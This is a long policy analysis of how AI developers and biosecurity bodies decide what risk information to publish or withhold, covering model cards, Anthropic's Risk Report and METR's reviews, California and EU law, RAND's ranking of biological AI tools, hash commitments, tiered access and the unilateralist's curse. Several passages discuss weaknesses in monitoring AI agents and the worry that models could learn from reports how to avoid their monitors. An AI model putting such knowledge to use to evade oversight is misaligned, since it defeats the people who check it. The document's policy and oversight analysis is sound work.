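| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No card met seven of the criteria for any test. None printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion. All three cards came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They had helped write the standard, so they were not neutral about its value. However, they sent their marks to the companies for comment before publishing.

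### Whether secrecy hides weak work

Security explains only some of these omissions. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out the scores of human experts, which other organisations had already published and which would be useless to an attacker. Readers could therefore see that the model had improved, but not that it might already match an expert. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be roughly level with them on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model had.

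Haste may have caused the gaps in reporting. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often test and report under great commercial time pressure. They also cite industries that deliberately concealed evidence of harm, including tobacco and asbestos. When haste and dishonesty leave the same gaps, outsiders cannot easily tell which was the cause.

People who have read both the secret and the public version of a document can judge it better than those who have read only the public one. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its own misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because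 the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the METR reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld them for safety rather than to hide poor work, because examples of monitoring failures would help attackers. But even a company that removes only dangerous material will tend to publish a document that is too reassuring, because safeguards' failures are more dangerous to publish than their successes.

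A company can correct for this by describing the overall effect of what it removed. For example, it could state that the withheld examples make its monitoring look worse, without describing them. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, and the review made a similar suggestion about an incident that Anthropic had removed entirely. According to The Next Web, the review described the incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

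The August report also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms that outside contractors used. Anthropic searched the records, had staff read the conversations that looked most worrying, and found no clearly concerning misuse. It then raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low, because that assessment had overlooked these platforms.

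Anthropic published this after it had closed the gap, as in the coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. Attackers could no longer use the information, and other developers could check whether they had made the same mistake. The episode also shows that a public rating can be wrong because the developer overlooked a problem, as well as because it kept one secret. Anthropic could not have told its readers about the gap in February because it had not considered those platforms. It now thinks other such unknown problems are more likely than it had assumed.

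Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with disclosing more than it had to, presuming it did not leave out the worst. Readers of the public version of Anthropic's report cannot check that presumption.

### Reasons for withholding

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

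Anthropic's Risk Report adds a reason for withholding details that has no parallel in biology or software. Anthropic worries that a future model could learn from the report how to avoid its monitors. The public version mentions gaps in the monitoring of AI agents but leaves the specific weaknesses to the unredacted version, partly to keep them out of search indexes and training data. With most threats, the holder of a ranking can hope that few attackers will read it, but an AI developer has to assume that its own models will read anything it puts online.

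The commercial reason is harder to assess because it can overlap with safety. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI development is dangerous, withholding that information serves safety, but any company would also want to keep it from competitors. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

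These redactions affected substantive findings as well as background detail. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

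The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. Such vagueness matters most when the true figure may be close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

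### What an outside reviewer can report

A reviewer who has seen the private evidence can publish a verdict on it. The agreement with the company determines how much more the reviewer can publish, and METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document or cut any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

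That right makes redactions much less misleading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In the November assessment, METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

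Giving a reviewer deeper access can mean that the public sees less of the evidence. METR called the October review, which rested entirely on one internal report, relatively lightweight, but Anthropic cut nothing from it. In the November work, METR had extensive private data, but readers did not see most of the important evidence. The subject matter explains some of the difference, since research speed is commercially sensitive. But a company is also likely to redact more when it has shown a reviewer more.

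A verdict without published evidence is satisfactory when the evidence clearly supports it. But much of what METR saw in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain what overall conclusion to draw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about such cases two months earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions, and that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view.

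Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn safety methods from each other, which they find legally and socially awkward to do in private. Scientists with no stake in an AI company could join the debate about standards. The public could tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that confidential information will always limit what evaluators can publish. Her argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI, and it is weaker for biological tests, where the evidence could help a human attacker directly.

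Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

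METR's record answers some of this criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) has also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, with access to five passages missing from the public version. However, METR's willingness to criticise the company doesn't give it any authority. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees', and it has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one, but all still depend on Anthropic's permission.

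### What the law requires

Laws now govern some of what developers publish and withhold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act also sets duties for the most powerful models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply.

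| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials get | Regular summaries of the risk from models in internal use, normally every three months | The full framework and model report, except where national security law prevents it |
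| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a developer may remove from public documents | Material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

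Neither California's rules nor the EU's require developers to publish test questions or elicitation methods. California's rule on redactions is more useful to outside readers. A developer that redacts material must describe what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as it safely can, and must keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. In Europe, officials see much more than the public does, so the quality of oversight depends largely on whether they have enough staff to read what developers submit. The EU code also expects developers to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

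Both systems can miss failures that have not yet hurt anyone. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. It probably would not have covered Anthropic's missing filters, since the company found no harm.

Legal duties may also make published frameworks less ambitious. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, so a company that promises more than the law demands can be penalised for breaking that promise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it was weaker than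 the company's main policy and contained nothing binding about models in internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The compliance document is therefore the better guide to what a developer has to do, and the voluntary policy to which threats the developer worries about.

Federal law could change these arrangements. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the existing FRONTIER Act proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that Anthropic's draft would override significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

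By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would address one of Gyges's main objections, because a company could not end the evaluators' access when it disliked their findings. The evaluators would still have to decide how much of what they saw to tell the public.

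## Choosing how much of a ranking to release, and to whom

In September 2025, the research group RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a threat ranking of AI tools for biology. These tools help biologists with work such as designing proteins and vaccines, but someone might misuse them. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools gave the public the method, the categories and the number of tools in each band, but did not name the tools.

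### What the Global Risk Index released

The compilers collected 1,131 tools from 76 countries. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides by one of the compilers, reports that 890 came from a search of the scientific literature, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. The compilers picked out 367 that might be among the most advanced and chose 57 of these for detailed assessment, aiming for a mixture of tasks, designs and capabilities that could be misused. They rated each tool on what someone could do by misusing it, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined the ratings into one score.

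| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the compilers advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Act to reduce the risk |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Lowest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Other writers have used these totals without needing the names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the index's finding that 61.5% of the red tools were fully open source, which puts them within reach of malicious users as well as scientists. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. This suggests that developers were not keeping the more worrying tools closed. A government could decide from these figures alone to pay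 for safeguards in open-source biology software.

Without the scores of individual tools, a critic could not check the figures as easily. Availability counts towards a tool's score, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable one that its developer restricts. The scoring method therefore creates part of the link between red ratings and open-source release. The critic would need the individual scores to find out how large that part is.

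RAND gave no reason for leaving out the names when it announced the index in its newsletter. A team that later tried to build on the index assumed RAND did this to limit an information hazard. That is plausible, because a list of names would let a reader download eight of the 13 tools (61.5%) the same day. But the compilers found most of their tools in published papers, so a specialist could probably guess some of the red ones, and withholding the names mainly protects against people who know too little to guess.

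### A substitute list

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* for a hackathon, a short research competition, in April 2026. They set out to map which American and British rules apply to the kinds of tool in the index. They chose protein engineering because the index had flagged it as the category with the most tools needing immediate action. They did not know which tools those were, so they used a database of 361 protein-engineering models from the research group Epoch AI. They traced 103 of the models to a country through their authors' affiliations, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom.

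The team then examined 18 laws, policies and guidance documents. None contained an enforceable rule that applied when an AI tool produced a protein design, before anyone had made anything physical. The substitute list was good enough for this finding, because the gap in the law applies to red tools and harmless ones alike. But the team could not use it to determine how many of the 13 red tools came from either country, or whether any existing rule applied to them. Manlangit and colleagues call their list a proxy for the index's selection, and acknowledge that the database omits some influential models and files others under a different heading.

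They also withheld their own files linking tools to risks, though they published the code and an interactive dashboard. They feared that naming capable tools next to gaps in regulation could help people misuse them. The precaution is reasonable, since an attacker would find the combination more useful than either part alone. But anyone who wants to check those links will have to build another list.

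Even careful writers find it hard to keep out all tool names. Manlangit and colleagues set out to discuss tools only by category, yet they name several well-known ones in their results and in their description of the data's limits. These mentions don't reveal how the index rated the tools, but they suggest that an editor applying a rule about names should check every part of a document, including the examples, footnotes and appendices.

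### Removing the order, the reasons or the threats

Banding hides only the order within each band, so it protects little when a band contains few threats. Suppose the institute that studied voice cloning labels scores of 12 or more red, scores from 9 to 11 amber and anything lower green. Fake calls to bank helplines are then the only red threat, so readers know which threat ranked first. If red starts at 10 instead, it also includes calls to relatives and the fake emergency announcement, and readers cannot tell which of the three ranked first. The institute should set the boundaries before it knows the scores, or someone may be tempted to move one to keep an awkward threat out of the red band.

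Bands are most useful to defenders when each one corresponds to a decision, as in the Global Risk Index. A funder learns more from knowing that a quarter of the tools need action than from an average score of 5.8.

Reporting by category removes individual entries. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends that developers test AI models before release, concentrating on capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as outbreaks that might become pandemics. A developer can follow this advice without knowing which existing models are the most dangerous. But a university cannot learn from a total of 13 red tools that one of them is its own, so somebody has to tell it privately.

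A holder can also publish the ranks without the reasons. Attackers then don't learn which obstacles have disappeared, but outsiders can't challenge reasoning they can't see, which was the problem with the British register's estimate of 100 deaths from a new disease. This method makes most sense when few people dispute the order and the reasons describe unrepaired weaknesses.

When everybody knows about the threats and the order is the sensitive part, the institute can do the reverse and publish its reasoning without the ranks. It could list its five voice-cloning threats alphabetically, with a page of reasoning on each. Experts could dispute the reasoning, and a bank could work out its own priorities. Readers may still infer the order, because people write more, and in stronger terms, about what worries them. To prevent this, an editor can give every entry the same headings and length, then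 check the result by asking a colleague who has not seen the ranks to guess them.

Some organisations publish a ranking of defences instead of threats. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) picked out seven strategies for reducing the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. RAND followed this in August 2026 with nine measures. Axios reports that they include controls on biological tools and datasets, and better public health preparedness.

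Funders can use a list of defences to see what to pay for. The list also reveals less than a list of threats would, because one defence often works against several threats. Attackers may still draw conclusions from it, as they can from the defender's spending in Powell's model. The larger drawback is that readers who do not know the threats cannot tell whether the defences fit them.

### How totals can identify a tool

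Readers can combine published totals with things they already know. The index's real totals reveal very little to someone who knows only that a tool was among the 1,131 collected. For that reader, the chance that the compilers rated it red is 13 in 1,131, or about 1%. If the reader learns it was among the 57 assessed, the chance rises to 13 in 57, or about 23%. The list of assessed tools would therefore be informative even without the ratings.

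Suppose the compilers also announced that one category contained eight of the 57 tools and that six of the eight were red. A specialist who could work out which eight they meant would give each a 75% chance of being red. The other 49 tools would share the remaining seven red ratings, so the chance for each would fall to 14%, and the specialist could give them less attention.

One more harmless-looking fact could be enough to identify the red tools. If the compilers mentioned that all the red tools in the category were open source, and the specialist knew that two of the eight were not, the specialist could conclude that the other six were red.

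| What the reader knows about a tool | Chance that it is red |
|---|---|
| It was among the 1,131 collected | 1% |
| It was among the 57 assessed | 23% |
| It belongs to a category with six red tools out of eight | 75% |
| It is also open source, as are all six red tools, but two of the eight are not | 100% |

An editor who checked each statement separately would have approved them all, so the compilers need to check the whole release together, along with everything they have published before. They could set a limit in advance, for example that no release may let a well-informed reader give any tool more than a 40% chance of being red. They would then have to combine categories or drop details until the release met the limit.

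Leaving out the most revealing number may not help. If the compilers published the total of 13 and red counts for seven of the eight categories that added up to seven, anyone could work out that the missing count was six. The blank would also show which category the compilers considered sensitive. Statistical offices have the same problem with census tables, and usually remove a second figure so that readers cannot calculate the first.

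Small groups cause a similar problem. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, an average of about 2.4 per country, so a table of ratings by country would come close to identifying individual tools.

Frequent updates can reveal a rating that no single edition would. Suppose a category has six red tools out of eight in January and seven out of nine in February. If the compilers added only one tool and changed no old ratings, the new tool must be red. If they instead wait until they have ten new tools to add, and the red total rises by three, a reader can infer only that each new tool has a 30% chance of being red.

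Marking material as secret can draw attention to it even when it contains nothing secret. Three of Zakaria's slides are available online still marked "not cleared for public release". It is unclear why. The slides contain only counts, recommendations and research that was already public, but a curious reader will look at them first. The guide to Britain's risk register avoids this problem by using a general statement about omissions.

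### Waiting for a defence

A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to build a defence, and for some threats the best time to do so has already passed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that once an AI model is released for anyone to download, nobody can contain it, and users can alter it to get past its safeguards. The same is true of the eight open-source tools that the index rated red. An assessor who examines a tool before its release can report the risks privately to the developer, who can still add safeguards or restrict access. After release, the defence has to come from others, such as the companies that screen DNA orders.

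A promise to publish "once a defence works" is also easy to evade. The holder of a ranking may never be satisfied with the defence, particularly if the ranking is embarrassing. A fixed date, on the other hand, may arrive before the defence works. The holder can combine the two by promising to publish when an independent reviewer confirms that the defence works, or after two years, whichever comes first. If the holder wants an exception for a threat that would still be disastrous then, it should let the reviewer grant one extension and explain the decision publicly.

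Outsiders must be able to check whether the condition has been met. For the fake emergency announcement, the condition could be that nine in ten broadcasters have passed a test of their alert systems. A vague condition such as "adequate protection" would let whoever wanted to delay decide whether it had been met.

The holder of a ranking can release more of it later but cannot take anything back, so it is usually safer to release less at first. However, restrictions tend to last when nobody is responsible for ending them. Naming a person and a date for each review keeps an entry from staying secret just because everyone has forgotten it.

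### Proving later what a secret ranking said

While publication is delayed, the public has to trust the holder not to rewrite the ranking. After a disaster, a ministry could move the relevant threat to the top and claim it had always been there. Publishing a *hash commitment* to the ranking at the start of the delay makes such rewriting detectable. Anthropic publishes this kind of code for software flaws it has not yet disclosed.

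A holder would make one as follows:

1. It finishes the ranking and saves it as a file. Every character counts, so even an extra space would change the result.
2. It generates a long random number, known as a *salt*, and adds it to the file.
3. It runs the file and salt through a hash function, a public formula such as SHA-256 that turns an input of any length into a code of 64 letters and digits. The same input always produces the same code, and nobody is known to have found a practical way to reconstruct the input or to find a different input with the same code.
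4. It publishes the code somewhere it cannot later alter, such as a newspaper or a public archive that records dates.
5. It keeps the file and the salt secret, with a copy of both in the care of a lawyer or an archive.
6. When the delay ends, it publishes the file and the salt. Anyone can run them through the same formula and compare the result with the code published earlier.

The salt stops readers from guessing the document. If a holder committed to the word "red", "amber" or "green" without a salt, a reader could run all three words through the formula and see which one matched. A longer document may also be guessable. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose 13 red tools from a list of 57, and a reader who knew the 57 names and the file's layout could test them all in about forty minutes at a billion guesses a second. A random 256-bit salt, a number up to 78 digits long, makes this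 search infeasible.

The matching code proves that the file existed in its current form by the day the code appeared. It doesn't prove that the ranking was accurate or that its compilers believed it. A dishonest holder could commit to ten different rankings and later reveal the one that turned out best. To guard against this, the holder should announce in advance that it will publish one numbered code for each edition, so that extra codes look suspicious.

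The code also cannot force the holder to publish. If the holder refuses or loses the salt, the public has only 64 meaningless characters, which is a good reason to deposit a copy with someone instructed to release it on a certain date. A hash commitment also lets an outside reviewer confirm that the published ranking is the one they reviewed.

A holder who expects to release entries at different times can give each entry its own salt and code. Once broadcasters had secured their systems, the institute could publish the emergency announcement entry and prove that its score and wording had not changed, while keeping the other entries secret. The number of codes would reveal the number of entries unless the institute added codes for blank pages.

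### Giving different readers different amounts

RAND intends to use tiered access for the successor to the index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as mostly static. The planned system will keep running automated searches for new tools, a language model will help sort them, and experts will review the important ones. Anyone will be able to read high-level summaries on a public website, but only "trusted government audiences" will get the detailed assessments. Britain similarly publishes a risk register but keeps the assessment behind it secret.

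RAND is planning a calculator for developers of biological tools. A developer will enter its tool's features and how it plans to release the tool, then receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards, but not a certificate of safety. Developers can therefore learn how risky their own tools may be without seeing anyone else's rating.

The calculator could also undo some of the secrecy. The features of an open-source tool are public, so a stranger could enter them and get an approximate rating for a tool RAND had not named. RAND could reduce this risk by checking who uses the calculator, or by having it recommend safeguards without giving a score. Publishing any scoring method carries some risk of this kind, but using a calculator takes much less expertise than applying a written method.

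NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, has proposed a framework for controlling access to biological AI tools. A developer would assess the tool's risk, set different levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. The holder of a ranking needs to do the same, and verification is the hardest part. A government email address shows where someone works but not what they will do with a document. The scientist whom the US Justice Department held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most such checks.

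Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the ranking in a given year, whether through malice, conviction or a lost laptop, and that they act independently. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a ranking in a given year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with 20 readers and about 63% with 200. Over five years, the chance with 20 readers rises to about 39%. The true rate could be much lower or higher, but a holder who wants to share a ranking with every hospital in a country should assume that it will eventually leak.

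A leak does less damage when each reader has only part of the ranking. A hospital needs to know what kind of emergency to prepare for, and a DNA supplier needs to know what its software should catch, but neither needs the whole ranking. Wording each copy slightly differently may help the ranking's holder trace a leak, and may discourage deliberate leaks, but it cannot undo one.

A leaked ranking can do more harm than a published one, because it arrives without advice for defenders and its secrecy makes it look important. The holder should therefore write a public version that includes advice before sharing the ranking with anyone, and be ready to release it the day a leak occurs.

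### Who is left out

Zakaria presented the index to the Asia Centre for Health Security in January 2026. Three months later, a researcher from the same centre helped build the substitute list at the hackathon. The planned observatory might not have spared the team this work, because it reserves the detailed assessments for governments.

RAND does not specify which governments it will trust. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and a government outside the trusted group might have a red tool in one of its universities without knowing it. Poorer countries would probably lose the most, because they have fewer specialists who could reconstruct the ranking and can less afford to waste money on the wrong defences. A disease that started with misuse in an excluded country could easily reach trusted countries.

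Holders of restricted material often trust their own government first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026, offers vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model. The programme shares a model rather than a ranking, but an American institute might well choose the same partners for a ranking. An international forum could instead decide which countries see restricted assessments, but its members would have to agree on whom to trust, and some may suspect each other of running weapons programmes.

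Tiered access can also concentrate knowledge. In its spring 2026 survey of biological AI, NTI observes that companies are building closed datasets, which could leave the most powerful capabilities with a few well-resourced organisations and make those capabilities harder for others to see. If only those organisations are trusted with detailed threat rankings, outsiders will know little about the tools or the dangers.

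Independent critics are the readers most likely to find mistakes in a ranking, and its holder has the least reason to give them access. The holder can refuse a persistent critic on security grounds, and outsiders can't tell whether those grounds are real. Someone other than the holder should therefore decide who gets access, as a non-profit does for the data withheld from the 2025 paper on DNA-order screening. Applicants who are refused should get a reason and a chance to appeal.

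The holder of a ranking can sometimes answer a critic's question without showing them the ranking. The hackathon team could have sent RAND its list of 53 American and British models and asked how many were among the 13 red tools. The team would have learned from that one number how closely its list matched the index.

This service would need limits, because a person who sent a list of one tool would learn that tool's rating. Refusing short lists would not be enough, because someone could send 53 names, then resend the list with one name removed and see whether the answer fell. The holder would have to keep a record of earlier questions and refuse new ones that differed from them by only a few names. It would also have to consider that two people asking similar questions might be working together.

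## Making the decision, and noticing when it was wrong

Rules about delaying publication and restricting access work only if one organisation controls the ranking. Often several groups have the same item on their lists, because their members read the same papers or attended the same workshop, and any of them can publish it.

### One holder is enough

Suppose ten groups hold an item that would do more harm than good if released, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and releasing it anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

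1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, each well-meaning holder estimates the value of releasing the item and is as likely to guess too high as too low, but the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. If V is the true value and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N holders wrongly favours a harmful release is 1 − F(−V)^N. When the errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation, this chance is 16% with one holder and about 50% with four.

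The 65% figure assumes that the ten groups make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. For groups that trained at the same universities and read the same journals, the chance is probably somewhere between the two.

Someone who publishes hazardous information that others have kept quiet is not always wrong to do so. Lewis and colleagues report that after the Australian mouse virus paper came out, stories circulated about other researchers who had got surprising and possibly hazardous results and thrown out their virus stocks. If the stories are true, several teams kept quiet before one published, yet some experts thought the paper had helped biosecurity.

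The same arithmetic applies to blocking a useful warning. If ten organisations must all approve it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will object 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

A cautious holder can keep information restricted without a formal veto if nobody else has it. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of expert interviews from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one expert complains that people who check DNA orders can ask the government which sequences are dangerous but receive only part of the answer. They may therefore approve an order that an official would have recognised as a threat.

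A majority vote protects against both mistakes. Suppose each member of a five-person panel independently has a 10% chance of being wrong about any item.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful item | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree to release it | 0.001% | 41% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The bottom row is too optimistic for most real panels, because members who share an employer or a profession tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing people with different backgrounds helps more than adding a sixth and seventh member who think like the rest.

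### When holders cannot meet

Holders often don't know who else has the item, and they may be unable to ask because describing it to a stranger could itself be the harmful release. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a holder reconsider its estimate of the value of publishing on the assumption that every other holder has decided against it. In one version of their model, the true values of publishing and the errors in holders' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone holder should publish if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two holders and to 1 with four.

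A holder that finds such calculations unrealistic can imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if it expects a majority to vote in favor. It can still believe the majority is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought".

The result of an imaginary vote can depend on who gets to vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak, but many members of the public might have voted for it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own proposal. They concede that past progress often came from people who ignored their contemporaries, though they add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually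 been beneficial.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better test of when the warning applies, which is whether later checks would catch an optimist's mistakes. Society often has such checks. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will follow. The curse matters most where these checks are missing, and Armstrong's examples are rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Many entries in a threat ranking for an emerging technology fit all three descriptions, and no testing stage follows publication.

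### Comparing the deciders

Five kinds of decision-maker could settle what happens to a ranking. Each has a different weakness.

| Decider | Knowledge | Interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the threats and the reasoning best, but seldom see secret intelligence | Publication helps their careers | To their employer, and to readers after publication |
| Journal or other publisher | Can consult specialists, though often not in security | Wants readers and a reputation for openness | To readers, usually after the decision |
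| Funder | Knows the project from the start | Wants visible results and no scandal | To its board or to government |
| Government classifier | May know what attackers are planning | Takes the blame for an attack, but little credit for useful research | To ministers and courts, often out of public view |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members and on full access | Has less at stake, unless the holder appoints it | Weak, unless it publishes its reasons |

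The authors should not decide alone whether to publish a ranking, because they have a strong interest in publishing it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* adds that scientific careers discourage researchers from seeking advice early, when the project could still be changed.

Journals have often been the last check, and a poor one. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey, now more than a decade old, in which only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 US directive also limited editors' options by leaving fundamental research either fully open or classified, and editors almost always chose to publish in full.

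At least one editor would not have accepted an outside verdict anyway. In 2005 the US biosecurity advisory board unanimously approved a paper in *Science* on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) treats his statement as evidence that scientists cannot be the only judges of such risks.

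Evans and colleagues are just as wary of officials. An official can expect blame for permitting something disastrous but no thanks for allowing research whose benefits usually arrive late, and so has reason to exaggerate dangers and restrict too much. Evans and colleagues propose borrowing a test from American free speech law. Under it, officials could suppress information only to serve a compelling public interest, and only if the restriction were narrow and no milder measure would work.

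A panel can be called independent when it isn't. The National Institutes of Health chose the members of the US advisory board and also funded the kind of research the board was supposed to judge. In 2014, as concern about laboratory accidents grew, the agency dismissed the board's remaining founding members.

The best arrangement for most rankings is probably an independent panel that decides by majority, with the authors explaining the threats and officials sharing what intelligence they can. The panel needs the authority to order either publication or delay, because a panel that can only object will act as one more veto. This is harder to arrange for international rankings. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that in the H5N1 dispute, no authority covered both a Dutch laboratory and an international journal.

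### A procedure from 2025

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. They designed it for research projects, but the holder of a ranking could follow most of the steps:

1. Before a project begins, its lead researcher fills in a ten-question form about the hazardous information it might produce, who could misuse it and what good it might do. This usually takes less than half an hour, and researchers who expect no hazard can skip several questions.
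2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the halfway point, the team completes a sixteen-question form. It scores four answers on the likelihood of harm and four on managing the consequences, each from 1 to 5.
3. The averages place the project on a five-by-five grid, which sorts it into one of four risk groups.
4. The center's leaders weigh that result against the written answers. In difficult cases they can call in a review board of internal and outside experts.
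5. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again, in case the work has produced a hazard that nobody expected.

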